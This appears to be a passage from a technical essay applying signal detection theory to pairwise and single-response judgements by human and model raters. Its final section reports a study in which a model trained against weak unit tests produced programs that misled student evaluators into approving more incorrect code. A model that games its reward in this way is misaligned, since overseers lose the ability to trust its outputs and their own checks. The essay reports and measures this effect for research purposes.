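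Pritchett and Murray compared the rules using the Akaike information criterion, which measures how well a model fits and adds a penalty of 2 for each parameter, so lower scores are better. For the first observer, the difference model scored 793.0 and the version with an indecision zone scored 795.0, so the extra parameter did not improve the fit. The model in which the observer judges each image separately scored 1,093.4, and the model in which the observer uses only one image scored 2,527.3. The models ranked in the same order for the other two observers.

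The best estimate of the indecision zone's width was zero for every observer, with 95% confidence intervals reaching up to 0.29, 0.25 and 0.00. But a zone about 0.30 wide would be hard to detect. The blur typically had a standard deviation of 0.25, and Pritchett and Murray show that adding such a zone has almost the same effect as raising that standard deviation to 0.30. The experiment therefore rules out a large indecision zone for these observers, but not a small one.

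The conditions also favoured the difference model. The observers had thousands of trials and constant feedback, so they could learn to compare the two intervals, which is the best rule when the noise is normally distributed. Human raters of language model responses often get no feedback, and two long answers are harder to compare than two disks.

### Weak signals and irrelevant locations

Experiment 2 gave a different result. Nine observers each completed about 10,000 trials in which two disks appeared together for a fifth of a second, half a degree to the left and right of where they were looking. They said which disk was brighter and again received feedback. Their accuracy ranged from 69% to 80%.

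None of the four rules matched the resulting plots. The boundary between answers was still roughly diagonal, but the region where the observer guessed was a triangle, wide where both disks gave little evidence and narrow where both gave a lot. When both signals were weak, the observer needed a larger difference between them to choose reliably.

Pritchett and Murray suggest that observers were uncertain where to look. In this account, an observer monitors the right location for each disk along with some irrelevant ones, and uses the strongest response from any of them as the evidence for that disk. Noise at an irrelevant location often exceeds a weak signal but rarely exceeds a strong one, so it interferes most when both disks give little evidence. The observer then picks the disk with the stronger evidence, as in the difference model.

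They simulated this observer with zero, one, two and eight irrelevant locations per disk. Even a little uncertainty produced triangles much like those of the human observers. It also raised the signal needed for 70% accuracy, from 1.1 times the standard deviation of the image noise with no irrelevant locations to 1.8 times with eight. The usual conversion gives a d′ of 0.74 in both cases, because it depends only on accuracy.

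Other mechanisms could produce the same triangle, including greater internal noise for weak signals or a threshold below which the visual system discards them. Pritchett and Murray say this experiment can't clearly distinguish the plain difference model from one with an indecision zone, because uncertainty affects the same part of the plot. Their measurement method also assumes a single set of weights, but an uncertain observer in effect uses several.

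The two tasks seem similar, but people behaved qualitatively differently in them. Pritchett and Murray conclude that there are no general rules for predicting how people will decide and that researchers need to investigate each task separately. The difference model is therefore a reasonable starting assumption for preference labels, but its success with black and white disks is weak evidence that it holds for essays or computer programs.

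### Randomise, record and report the order

People who collect preference labels should randomise which response comes first, record the order for every label, and report accuracy separately for each order. Randomising keeps a position bias from being mistaken for an ability to find the better response, but the bias can still lower the pooled accuracy. Correcting for that requires p₁ and p₂, which nobody can calculate unless the dataset records the order.

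A small dataset may not reveal the bias. With 50 pairs in each order and an accuracy of about 76%, the difference between p₁ and p₂ has a standard error of 8.5 percentage points, so an 8.6-point gap is only about one standard error. The test would need about 400 pairs in total, rather than 100, for the same gap to be two standard errors.

The bias may also not affect a study's conclusions. *The empirical characteristics of human pattern vision defy theoretically-driven expectations* checked a large set of vision experiments for a preference for the left or right side of the screen. Individual biases were roughly symmetrical around zero, with a mean of −0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.17, and correcting for them changed none of the study's conclusions. The study reported the uncorrected estimates as its main results because they were more robust.

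If raters can answer "undecided", the dataset should keep those answers as a separate category. Counting each one as half right and half wrong, as the nineteenth-century psychologist Gustav Fechner did, gives the same expected accuracy as having the rater pick either option with equal probability. In the earlier example, splitting the undecided answers this way would reduce d′ from 1.34 to 1.00.

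Separate accuracies can still miss a bias that changes from one pair to the next. *The Role of Response Bias in Perceptual Learning* argues that, in forced choice, such a bias may be larger than a constant preference. It cites one experiment in which observers tended to avoid the interval where they had just been correct, and another in which they tended to repeat their previous answer. *Contradictory Behavioral Biases Result from the Influence of Past Stimuli on Perception* attributes some biases to the effect of earlier stimuli on how people perceive current ones.

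Suppose a rater's bias of 0.69 favours the first response in half of the pairs and the second in the other half, depending on the previous choice. Accuracy would then be 76% in both orders, and the corrected formula would give a d′ of 1.00 even though the true value is 1.12. To detect this, a researcher also needs to know the sequence in which each rater saw the pairs, to calculate p₁ and p₂ separately after each kind of previous choice.

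## The same responses judged alone and side by side

A developer who wants to use a rater as a filter needs to know how well the rater judges responses one at a time, but may have only pairwise choices. A d′ calculated from those choices can mispredict how well the rater judges single responses, even if the rater always picks the response with more evidence and favours neither position. The prediction also requires that the evidence from the two responses varies independently, and that the rater would get the same evidence from each response alone.

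### What two answers to one prompt have in common

Preference datasets usually pair two answers to the same prompt, so it is doubtful that the evidence from each answer is independent. The prompt and the rater's knowledge of its subject raise or lower the evidence from both answers together. A rater who knows little about medieval tax law may find both a right answer and a wrong one convincing, while a rater judging proofs in their own field may suspect both until they have checked every step.

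This shared part adds the same amount to both sides of a comparison, so it cancels. It remains when a rater judges one answer alone, so the rater can't tell whether an answer about medieval tax law sounds convincing because it is right or because any answer on that topic would.

Let ρ be the correlation between the evidence from the two responses in a pair, and keep the variance of one response's evidence at 1. A share ρ of that variance then comes from the common part, S, and the remaining 1 − ρ comes from the response itself. The evidence is

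correct response: d′ + S + E₁

incorrect response: S + E₂,

where E₁ and E₂ are independent and each has variance 1 − ρ. Subtracting the second line from the first removes S and leaves d′ + E₁ − E₂, which has a mean of d′ and a variance of 2(1 − ρ). The pairwise accuracy is therefore Φ(d′/√(2(1 − ρ))), and solving for d′ gives

d′(single) = √(2(1 − ρ)) · z(p).

With ρ = 0, this is the usual conversion. With ρ = 0.5, the square root is 1, so a pairwise accuracy of 76% corresponds to a single-response d′ of 0.71 instead of 1.00. Every rater in the next table picks the correct response in 76% of pairs.

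| Correlation, ρ | d′ for single responses | Right single judgements, neutral criterion | F when H = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 1.12 | 71% | 57% |
| 0 | 1.00 | 69% | 61% |
| 0.25 | 0.87 | 67% | 66% |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 64% | 72% |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 60% | 78% |
| 0.9 | 0.32 | 56% | 83% |

A strict rater who approves 10% of incorrect responses would approve about 57 of 200 correct ones if the correlation were 0.5, compared with 78 if the evidence were independent. The first row shows a negative correlation, which Thurstone thought a contrast between the two items might produce.

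When ρ is 0.5, the figure of 1.00 still describes answers to the same prompt. S is the same for all of them, so only the responses' own variation counts, and the distance between the means is 1.00 in units of that smaller spread. A developer who generates several answers to a prompt and keeps the best one needs this figure, while one who applies a single approval standard to answers from thousands of prompts needs the 0.71.

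Pairwise accuracy equals the area under the single-response ROC curve only when the evidence for the two responses is independent, so the correlation also makes these two measures differ. In this example the area across all prompts is 0.69, which is also how often the rater would be right if each pair combined a correct answer to one prompt with an incorrect answer to another. A researcher who has this area, A, can estimate the correlation from 1 − ρ = [z(A)/z(p)]², if nothing else differs between the two tasks.

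### Why pairs alone cannot reveal the correlation

*Remarks on the method of paired comparisons* (Mosteller, 1951) showed that Case V can assume equal correlation between all pairs instead of zero correlation, with the same calculations. The variance of the evidence difference is 2σ²(1 − ρ), where σ is the standard deviation of the evidence from one item and ρ is the correlation between the evidence from two items. Since the scale has no natural unit, Mosteller set this variance to 1. The order and relative distances of the items are then the same whatever the correlation is.

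Mosteller thought this greatly eased the assumptions. He could easily imagine attitude questions with nearly equal correlations, such as 0.34, 0.38 and 0.42, but found it hard to imagine a set with no correlation.

Pairwise accuracy does not determine d′ for single responses, because it depends on σ and ρ only in combination. For example, suppose the mean evidence for correct and incorrect responses differs by 1 for each of two raters. One has a σ of 1 and a ρ of 0, and the other has a σ of 1.41 and a ρ of 0.5. Both have a difference variance of 2, so their pairwise choice probabilities are the same, and more pairs of the same kind would not distinguish them. Their single-response d′ values, however, are 1.00 and 0.71.

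Using a single ρ assumes that the correlation is the same for every pair of responses. The evidence for two answers to an arithmetic question may be only weakly correlated, while the evidence for two essays on an unfamiliar subject may be strongly correlated. If the correlation varies in this way, ρ is only a rough average, and the evidence difference follows a mixture of normal distributions with different spreads.

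### A criterion that wavers

Single judgements are also noisy because a rater's standard can shift, a problem that comparisons largely avoid. A rater may approve a borderline answer, then reject it after reading ten excellent ones. Wickelgren (1968) argued in *Unidimensional Strength Theory and Component Analysis of Noise in Absolute and Comparative Judgments* that such shifts harm single judgements more than comparisons.

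Suppose the rater's criterion varies from one judgement to the next with a standard deviation of τ, independently of the evidence. The rater approves a response when its evidence exceeds the criterion, and the difference between the two has a variance of 1 + τ². The measured d′ is therefore the true d′ divided by √(1 + τ²). With a τ of 1, a true d′ of 1.00 is measured as 0.71.

A comparison has no approval criterion, but the rater's preference for one position could vary in a similar way. If that preference also has a standard deviation of 1, the variance of the evidence difference rises from 2 to 3. Pairwise accuracy then falls from 76% to 72%, and the usual conversion gives a d′ of 0.82. The same variability lowers the estimate less than it does when responses are judged alone, because the evidence difference already has more variance.

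A wavering criterion with a τ of 1 has exactly the same effect on single judgements as a correlation of 0.5, and we can't tell the two apart from approvals and rejections alone. They need different remedies, though. Clear approval rules and worked examples might steady a criterion, but they wouldn't teach a rater about an unfamiliar subject such as medieval tax law.

Pooling raters causes the same problem even if each rater's criterion stays constant. When strict and lenient raters' approvals go into one table, the differences between their criteria have the same effect as shifts in a single rater's criterion. Calculating d′ separately for each rater removes the effect of differences between raters, but not the effect of shifts within a rater.

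### Ranking by single scores

So far we have assumed that the rater gets the same evidence from a response whether judging it alone or side by side with another. To test this, a researcher can have the rater score each response alone, then count how often the correct response in a pair has the higher score. If the evidence is the same, and the scores record it finely enough, this share should match the accuracy of direct comparisons. The prompt's difficulty can't explain a gap, because it affects both scores and cancels in the comparison.

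*PERSEVALBENCH* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) had five language models rate the same responses alone and side by side. The benchmark tests whether a rater can tell when an assistant misuses what it knows about a user. In one scenario, the user first insists on a fully online degree, then gets steadier working hours and says that a hybrid programme, taught partly in person, would be fine. The correct response uses the new preference, and the incorrect one still requires the programme to be fully online. A language model wrote the 403 pairs so that the two responses in each differ mainly in how they use the conversation history.

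When the raters scored each response alone from 1 to 5, the correct response scored higher in 63.0% of pairs, the two tied in 35.9%, and the incorrect response scored higher in the remaining pairs, about 1.1%. When the raters saw both responses together, they chose the correct one 89.0% of the time, averaged over both orders of presentation.

Counting ties as half right raises the accuracy of the single scores to 81%. The usual conversion gives a d′ of 1.24 for the scores and 1.73 for the direct choices. Nearly all of this gap comes from ties, so it is not strong evidence that raters see more when they compare. If a finer scale had separated the tied pairs and put the correct response ahead in 72% of them, the scores would have been right in 89% of all pairs, the same as the direct choices.

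As another check, the formula for "undecided" answers gives a d′ of [z(0.630) − z(0.011)]/√2, or 1.85, if the scores tie whenever the evidence differs by less than a fixed amount. This is slightly more than the direct choices imply. The estimate is fragile because it pools five raters, a five-point scale doesn't produce ties in quite this way, and a reversal rate of 2% instead of 1.1% would lower it to 1.69. But it shows that a coarse scale could account for the whole difference between 81% and 89%.

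Liu and colleagues' main task is closer to real approval. The rater sees one response and says whether it uses the history correctly, too little or too much. One family of errors covers responses that rely on an outdated preference or give a preference the wrong weight. For these, the paper counts either "too little" or "too much" as recognising the error, so the published results directly give the approval rates. The table below combines these rates with the approval rates for all correct responses, for the four raters whose individual results are public.

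| Model rater | Approves correct, H | Approves incorrect, F | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 75.4% | 34.4% | 1.09 |
| GLM-5 | 87.8% | 39.3% | 1.44 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 89.1% | 36.9% | 1.57 |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5% | 66.4% | 1.54 |

Qwen3-32B's d′ is close to DeepSeek-V3.2's, even though it misses two thirds of these errors, far more than the other raters, because it also approves nearly every correct response. If the evidence has equal variance, Qwen3-32B differs from DeepSeek-V3.2 mainly in having a more lenient criterion. All four d′ values are below the 1.73 from pairs, which is consistent with the conversion overstating single-response sensitivity. The comparison is rough because the pairwise figure covers a fifth rater and every kind of error, and because these errors produced the most ties in the single scores.

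### How much a coarse scale explains

A better test keeps the scale the same and changes only what the rater sees. In *MENLO*, Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025) had eight language models grade responses from 1 to 5 for how closely they matched the quality expected of a native speaker, in 47 language varieties. Each model saw and graded responses one at a time in one condition and two at a time in the other, without having to name a winner. The researchers then derived a win, loss or tie from the grades and compared it with the result from human grades.

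Seeing both responses raised the share of matching results by 10 to 18 percentage points. For GPT-4.1, it rose from 42% to 59%. The five grades were available in both conditions, so the number of steps on the scale can't fully explain the increase. The grades also moved closer to the human grades.

A second comparison bears on the wavering criterion. Whitehouse and colleagues gave some raters three graded examples before they scored individual responses. The examples increased agreement on individual grades, but changed the rate of agreement on wins, losses and ties by no more than three percentage points in either direction. They apparently helped raters place a response on the scale, but not decide which of two responses was better.

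Two features of the study limit what it can show about d′. The standard is other people's grades, so the result measures agreement rather than correctness. Those people also saw both responses together when grading, as did model raters in the side-by-side condition, which may explain part of the models' advantage in that condition.

A finer scale doesn't help if a rater uses only one end of it. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two older OpenAI models judged 29 pairs of good responses, 50 times by scoring each response alone and 50 times by comparing the two directly. On a ten-point scale, the average scores were 9.3 and 9.4, and the two responses in a pair typically differed by only 0.2 to 0.4 points. Yet in direct comparisons, each model went against its own majority verdict only about 14% of the time on average, and on roughly three pairs in ten it never did.

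Yagubyan concludes that forced choice can make weak or nonexistent differences look decisive. The same results would appear if the models detected real differences but had no room to express them between 9 and 10. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because it has no independent measure of which response was better. A consistent preference could come from a real difference in quality or from a bias toward one style.

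The instructions matter as well as the scale. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) rescored the same questions with the same model raters, using both a general rubric with scores from 0 to 5 and the benchmark's own template, which had scores from 1 to 10 and reference answers for some subjects. The template raised the share of score variation that reflected real differences between the AI systems from 4.8% to 8.4%. Anand changed the scale, the wording and the reference answers together, so their separate effects are unknown. A low d′ from single scores may still come partly from a poor scoring template.

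### Do raters agree more when they compare?

Anand's main concern is whether different raters rank AI systems in the same order. The measure is the reliability, from 0 to 1, that a single model rater would reach with unlimited questions. It falls below 1 when raters disagree about which systems are better. With the general rubric and six current raters, reliability ranged from 0.80 to 0.93 across four sets of questions. It was 0.99 when four raters instead compared each system's answers with those of a fixed opponent.

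This pairwise result comes from only 11 systems, and its 95% interval runs from 0.93 to 1.00, so the advantage over the best set of single scores could be very small. The result measures reliability, not accuracy, but it suggests that some of the disagreement in single scores disappears in comparisons. That is a reason to expect a d′ from pairs to overstate the accuracy of single scores.

In the side-by-side comparisons, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when the same answer came second. This position effect had a standard deviation of 7.3 points across systems and reached 25 points for one of them. At a pooled accuracy of 76%, correcting for even a 25-point gap between the two orders raises d′ only from 1.00 to 1.09, whereas a correlation of 0.5 would lower it to 0.71.

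These results all come from models. The closest human evidence is in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), in which 15 specialists in Chinese painting judged 150 paintings in both formats. Five specialists covered each of three categories, such as landscapes. They rated every painting in their category from 1 to 5 on composition, colour and three other qualities. After two days' rest, they compared 612 pairs from the same category, with ties allowed.

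The experts agreed more when they compared paintings than when they rated them. Kendall's W, which is 1 when everyone produces the same ranking and near 0 when the rankings are unrelated, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. But a ranking from comparisons uses about 24 judgements of each painting, and a ranking from ratings uses only one. Zhao and colleagues also turned each expert's ratings into implied choices on the same 612 pairs. All five experts agreed on 42% of pairs in direct comparisons and 29% in the choices implied by ratings. This is a fairer test of the two methods, although the five-point scale again forces ties that an expert might have been able to break.

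The ratings also show how much human criteria can differ. The experts had studied reference paintings for each score and could revisit them at any time, yet their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. One expert used the extreme scores of 1 and 5 for 10% of ratings, another for 81%. If a researcher counted a 4 or 5 as approval and pooled the experts, these differences would lower d′ as a wavering criterion does. They wouldn't directly lower Kendall's W, which depends only on how each expert ranks the paintings.

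These results don't give a human d′ for either format, because paintings have no outside standard of quality comparable to a unit test. The closest substitute was a grouping into high, medium and low quality that came from the experts' own discussion. For sets of three paintings, one from each group, rankings from comparisons gave the right order 92% of the time and rankings from ratings 86%. The experts always did the ratings first, so they knew the paintings better by the time they compared them.

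Jang and colleagues' word experiment provides human evidence in the other direction. Judgements of single words predicted pairwise accuracy to within about one percentage point once the model allowed for unequal variance. Participants seem to have used much the same evidence in both tasks. But the two words in a pair were not responses to a common prompt, and recognising a word takes far less work than checking a page of reasoning.

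### When a comparison is the poorer test

Seeing two responses together can also draw a rater's attention to style rather than content. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested four open language models from 2024 as raters. After a rater preferred one of two responses, another model rewrote the losing response to be more assertive, elaborate or flattering without changing its content. The rewritten response then won about 35% of the time in direct comparisons, but only about 9% of the time when the rater scored each response alone on a scale of 1 to 7.

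Low sensitivity could explain part of that difference, since a rater who gives every response the same score can't be swayed. When two responses followed their instructions equally well, raters gave them equal scores in 85% to 93% of pairs when scoring each response alone, but the same raters declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons. A tie was the correct answer for these pairs, but a rater who gave every response the same score would also have been correct.

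A further experiment makes insensitivity a less likely explanation. One response followed three formatting instructions, which a program could check, and the other broke one, two or all three. With plain wording, the two largest raters usually identified the better response in both formats. When Tripathi and colleagues made the worse response more assertive, pairwise accuracy fell sharply, especially when that response broke only one or two instructions, but the accuracy of single scores hardly changed.

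A d′ from such pairs would understate how well the rater judges single responses. Suppose a rater has a d′ of 1 and ignores tone when judging responses alone, but in comparisons adds half a unit to the evidence for an assertive response. If the incorrect response is always the assertive one, pairwise accuracy falls from 76% to 64%, and the usual conversion gives a d′ of 0.50. If the assertive response is equally often the correct one, accuracy falls only to 75%, and the conversion gives 0.94. The size of the understatement therefore depends mostly on whether style is correlated with correctness in the dataset.

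The two kinds of study reached different conclusions, but they also used different materials. Liu and colleagues kept the style of each pair similar, so comparing the responses revealed the one relevant difference. Tripathi and colleagues deliberately added an irrelevant one. In ordinary preference data, two responses usually differ in both relevant and irrelevant ways.

### Which way the conversion errs

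The table below shows how large each error is in an example where √2 · z(p) should predict the d′ for single responses. The rows on guessing and separate judgement use raters from the discussion of two-interval experiments.

| What goes wrong | √2 · z(p) | d′ for single responses | The conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers share half of their variance | 1.00 | 0.71 | Overstates |
| Approval criterion wavers, with τ = 1 | 1.00 | 0.71 | Overstates |
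| Rater guesses when undecided between two responses | 1.00 | 1.34 | Understates |
| Rater judges each response separately, then guesses if the verdicts match | 0.71 | 1.00 | Understates |
| Assertive wording favours the incorrect response in pairs | 0.50 | 1.00 | Understates |

The conversion also overstates single-response sensitivity if comparing responses reveals errors that the rater would otherwise miss, as Whitehouse and colleagues' results suggest it does for models. The conversion understates sensitivity if having to keep two long answers in mind makes the rater's evidence about each one worse. Unequal variance can make the estimate too high or too low, depending on the criterion.

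Errors in opposite directions can cancel out. The guessing rater in the table has a d′ of 1.34 for single responses with independent evidence. If the responses also shared half of their variance, this would fall to 0.95, close to the converted value of 1.00. A close match between the two tasks is therefore weak evidence that the assumptions behind the conversion hold.

For model raters, overstatement seems more likely when the two responses have a similar style, although coarse scores make the gap look larger than it is. The painting study suggests the same for people, but it measured agreement instead of accuracy. Checking a particular rater requires single judgements of the same responses, on a scale fine enough to avoid most ties. If single scores rank the two answers to a prompt less accurately than direct comparisons do, the rater is getting different evidence in the two tasks or scoring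 inconsistently. If single scores rank answers to the same prompt well but answers to different prompts badly, the cause is probably something the answers to each prompt share.

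## Human choices between accurate and falsified answers

Most of the experiments that compared pairwise judgments with single scores used models as raters. Findeis and colleagues built factual pairs in which one answer is known to be accurate, so we can convert human annotators' choices into d′. The annotators could also declare a tie, so d′ depends partly on how we count ties.

### One hundred pairs and three annotators

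Findeis and colleagues sampled 100 factual prompts and had GPT-4o mini write two answers to each. The answers were about five sentences long in 80 pairs and about eight in the other 20. The researchers planted one to three errors in one answer, then corrected any obvious errors they noticed in the other. Three non-expert annotators judged every pair. On average, they declared a tie in 18% of pairs and picked the more accurate answer in 76.83% of the rest. These percentages match 189 correct choices (63%), 57 wrong ones (19%) and 54 ties (18%) among the 300 labels.

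The paper's description of the dataset doesn't include the annotators' instructions or individual results. It is unclear whether they could search the web or had to judge only accuracy. If the instructions asked only for the better answer, some of the 57 wrong choices may reflect a preference for one answer's style.

One published pair is about the Leaning Tower of Pisa. The less accurate answer gives the tower nine storeys and suggests that sabotage may have contributed to the lean. The other gives it eight storeys and attributes the lean to the soil. Someone who knows nothing about the tower can see that the answers disagree about the number of storeys and consider which is right. With only one answer, they would have no particular reason to question the number.

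The ranking may sometimes be wrong, because the researchers could have missed a subtle error in the answer they did not falsify. They describe the falsified answer as only "likely" to be less accurate. If the ranking were wrong in three of the 100 pairs, an observed accuracy of 76.8% would correspond to a true accuracy of about 78.5%, and d′ would rise from 1.04 to 1.12.

### Three ways to treat a tie

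The usual conversion needs a pairwise accuracy, p, and a tie is neither right nor wrong.

The simplest solution is to drop the ties. Then p is 63/(63 + 19), or 0.768, and d′ is √2 × 0.733 = 1.04. This assumes that annotators forced to choose in the tied pairs would also have been right 77% of the time. That is hard to believe, since people probably declare ties mostly in the pairs they find hardest.

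Splitting the ties evenly counts half of them as correct, so p is 0.63 + 0.09 = 0.72 and d′ is 0.82. This assumes that the annotators could only have guessed on the tied pairs.

The indecision model offers a third option. Suppose the annotators declare a tie whenever the evidence for the two answers differs by less than w. They pick the more accurate answer if its lead is greater than w, and the falsified one if that answer leads by more than w. With the other assumptions of Case V, this gives two equations:

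Φ((d′ − w)/√2) = 0.63

Φ((−d′ − w)/√2) = 0.19.

Applying z to both sides and multiplying by √2 gives d′ − w = 0.47 and −d′ − w = −1.24. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 2d′ = 1.71, so d′ is 0.86. Adding them gives w = 0.39.

A rater with this d′ who always picked the answer with more evidence would be right in 73% of pairs. Clear choices account for 63 of those 73 percentage points, so the model implies that the more accurate answer had slightly more evidence in about 54% of the ties. The three methods therefore differ in how often they assume the annotators would have been right in the tied pairs (77%, 50% or 54%). The third figure at least follows from a model of why people declare ties, but two proportions are too few to test that model.

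Food scientists use the same model for taste tests that allow the answer "no difference", a format they call 2-AC. In *Estimation of the Thurstonian model for the 2-AC protocol*, Bojesen Christensen, Lee and Brockhoff (2012) explain how to calculate the model's standard errors and how many tests a study needs. They also show that the model is closely related to the cumulative probit model, a standard regression method for ordered answers. Software for R, documented on RDocumentation, fits the model to the three answer counts and gives a confidence interval for d′.

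Taste tests also provide some evidence for the model, which predicts that people will have the same d′ whether or not they can declare a tie. *Corroborating the 2-AFC and 2-AC Thurstonian models* (2004) tested this with salt solutions of different strengths and found an average d′ of 1.66 in forced choice and 1.54 with the "no difference" option. These values are fairly close, corresponding to forced-choice accuracies of 88% and 86%. But comparing two sips of salt water is much simpler than checking two paragraphs of facts.

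The equations also assume that the indecision zone is centred on zero, meaning that the annotators favour neither position. The published percentages combine both orders, and García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana warn that order effects can make pooled data uninterpretable. Taste researchers can measure position bias with placebo pairs, which contain two samples of the same product. *A Thurstonian Model and Statistical Inference for the 2-Alternative Choice Test* (Bi, Lee and O'Mahony, 2015) proposes a model that uses placebo and ordinary pairs together.

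A researcher could test the fit with pairs of differently worded answers that contain no planted errors, since annotators would notice if the texts were identical. The fit predicts that annotators would declare a tie in only about 22% of such pairs. A much higher rate would suggest that they don't compare the answers as the model assumes.

The treatment of ties also affects comparisons with model raters. Findeis and colleagues' GPT-4o rater could search the web and had to pick one of the two answers. It picked the more accurate one in 81% of pairs, four percentage points better than the human raters if we drop their ties and nine points better if we split them. Splitting seems fairer, because dropping ties lets the human raters skip pairs that the model had to answer.

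### Predictions for single answers

We can use each d′ to predict how the annotators would have judged the answers one at a time. The table below assumes equal variance and independent evidence.

| Treatment of ties | d′ | F when H = 90% | H when F = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 1.04 | 60% | 40% |
| Split them evenly | 0.82 | 68% | 32% |
| Fit an indecision zone | 0.86 | 66% | 34% |

Under the indecision model, a lenient annotator who approved 90% of accurate answers would also approve about two thirds of falsified ones. If the two answers to each prompt shared half of their variance, the single-response d′ would be 0.60 and the annotator would approve 75% of falsified answers. Nobody has tested these predictions on these answers, because the annotators saw them only in pairs.

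An annotator comparing answers with planted errors may also work like the error-spotting rater from the earlier example, whose evidence isn't normally distributed. If such an annotator found an error in 44% of pairs, declared a tie in 18% and guessed in the other 38%, they would get 63% correct, 19% wrong and 18% tied, as in the real data.

The labels fit an error-spotting annotator and a rater with normal evidence equally well, but the two would judge single answers differently. The error-spotting annotator would approve all of the accurate answers and 56% of the falsified ones. A rater with normal evidence and a d′ of 0.86 who approved 56% of falsified answers would approve only 84% of accurate ones. Splitting the ties is right for the error-spotting annotator because 72% is the area under their single-response ROC curve.

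### Easy and hard pairs

The pairs in this dataset probably varied in difficulty. If an annotator has a 30% chance of noticing each planted error, they will notice at least one in 30% of the answers with one error, 51% of those with two and 66% of those with three. A wrong century is also easier to notice than a date that is off by two years.

A single d′ can be misleading when pairs vary in difficulty. Suppose annotators can't tell the answers apart in half of the pairs, where d′ is 0, but have a d′ of 2 in the other half. They will be right in 50% of the hard pairs and 92% of the easy ones, or 71% overall. The usual conversion turns 71% into a d′ of 0.79, although the average d′ is 1. As with averaged reward gaps, the mismatch arises because Φ flattens as d′ grows. Going from a d′ of 0 to 1 adds 26 percentage points of accuracy, while going from 1 to 2 adds only 16.

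Using the average d′ of 1 wouldn't solve the problem. If accurate answers look equally convincing in both halves and an annotator approves 90% of them, the annotator would approve 90% of the hard falsified answers and 24% of the easy ones, or 57% overall. A d′ of 0.79 predicts 69% and a d′ of 1 predicts 61%, so both underestimate how well the annotator separates accurate answers from falsified ones. Under a strict criterion, both overestimate it. An annotator who approved only 10% of falsified answers would approve 20% of accurate ones, but the two values of d′ predict 31% and 39%.

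If people tie more often on hard pairs, dropping the ties leaves a larger share of easy pairs. The 1.04 would then come from an easier set of pairs than the one the annotators judged.

A researcher who knows how many errors each answer contains can report accuracy separately for answers with one, two and three errors. Pairs within each group would still differ, but the breakdown would show whether d′ varies widely with the number of errors. If 100 pairs were split evenly, each group would have about 33. With one label per pair, the standard error of d′ in each group would be about 0.3, so the study would need more pairs to compare the groups reliably.

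### Three labels on every pair

The dataset has 300 labels but only 100 pairs. If one annotator misses a subtle error, the others are likely to miss it too, so a second label on the same pair adds less information than a label on a new pair.

Let r be the correlation between two annotators' results on the same pair, with correct scored as 1 and wrong as 0. For N pairs with m labels each, and leaving ties aside, the variance of the average accuracy is

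p(1 − p)/(Nm) × (1 + (m − 1)r).

If r is 0, the 300 labels are independent. If r is 1, the three annotators always agree, so the 300 labels carry only as much information as 100 independent labels. For the d′ of 0.86, the standard error would be 0.10 in the first case and 0.17 in the second. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.7 to 1.1 in the first case and from about 0.5 to 1.2 in the second.

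Differences in difficulty are enough to create such a correlation, even if annotators work separately and make independent mistakes on any given pair. In the mixture of pairs with d′ values of 0 and 2, r is 0.22, so 300 labels give about as much precision as 210 independent ones. Each additional annotator helps less. With 100 pairs from that mixture, even an unlimited number of annotators couldn't reduce the standard error of the converted d′ below about 0.09, because a different 100 pairs might contain more easy ones.

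The three annotators are also a small sample, and treating their average accuracy as that of one rater hides any differences between them. For example, accuracies of 60%, 77% and 94% would average 77%, which converts to a d′ of 1.04, but the average of the three annotators' own d′ values would be 1.20. If the differences were that large, another three annotators could easily average ten percentage points higher or lower.

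One annotator could also have declared all 54 ties. If all three had a d′ of 0.90 but only one declared ties, fitting a single indecision zone to the pooled labels would give a d′ of 0.83. That error is smaller than the sampling error, but judging more pairs would not remove it.

In a thesis on sensory tests, Linander criticises the common practice of ignoring differences between assessors and proposes models that estimate them on the d′ scale along with differences between products. Fitting such a model requires knowing who gave each label, so a dataset should identify its annotators, at least by ID number. Resampling whole pairs with all their labels accounts for differences between pairs, but not for the small number of annotators.

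### People judging single programs

In the programming study by Wen and colleagues, the ten students judged programs one at a time, some written before the model's reinforcement learning and some after, so the study measured false-approval rates directly. The researchers didn't have enough human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest unit tests for each problem. This reward imitated the students' reliance on a few simple tests. It had a correlation of 0.59 with their evaluations, almost as high as the correlation between different students' evaluations.

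| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect programs approved, F | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Wrong verdicts on all programs | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The first row covers only problems that both versions of the model failed, so that the comparison uses the same problems. The increase doesn't seem to come from carelessness. The students spent slightly longer on the later programs, an average of 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests. Nine of the ten students made more errors after the training. One program passed all four of a student's tests, and the student was certain it was correct, but it passed only 26.8% of the full set.

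The paper doesn't state the hit rates, and it gives the levels of approval and correctness only as bars in a chart. The reported changes are still informative. Let c be the share of programs that are correct. Then

approval rate = cH + (1 − c)F

error rate = c(1 − H) + (1 − c)F.

Subtracting the error rate from the approval rate leaves c(2H − 1). Training raised the approval rate by 14.3 percentage points and the error rate by 14.4, so this difference hardly changed. Wen and colleagues found that correctness barely changed either, so H must also have stayed about the same. Nearly all the additional approvals therefore went to incorrect programs.

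Estimating H itself requires a value for c. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll measured the starting model's accuracy at 35%. If the students approved 29.6% of all incorrect programs from that model, those mistakes account for 19.2 of the 31.3 points of error. The other 12.1 points must come from rejected correct programs. Dividing 12.1 by 35 gives a rejection rate of about 35% for correct programs, so H is about 65% and d′ about 0.9.

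The same calculation after training, with F at 47.9% and c still at 35%, gives an H of 58%, which conflicts with the finding that H hardly changed. This is probably because the students' approval rate for problems that both versions failed differs from their rate for all incorrect programs. If H is either 58% or 65% both before and after training, and F is recalculated to match the error rates, d′ falls from about 0.9 to about 0.3. These reconstructions are rough, but the fall is large with either value of H.

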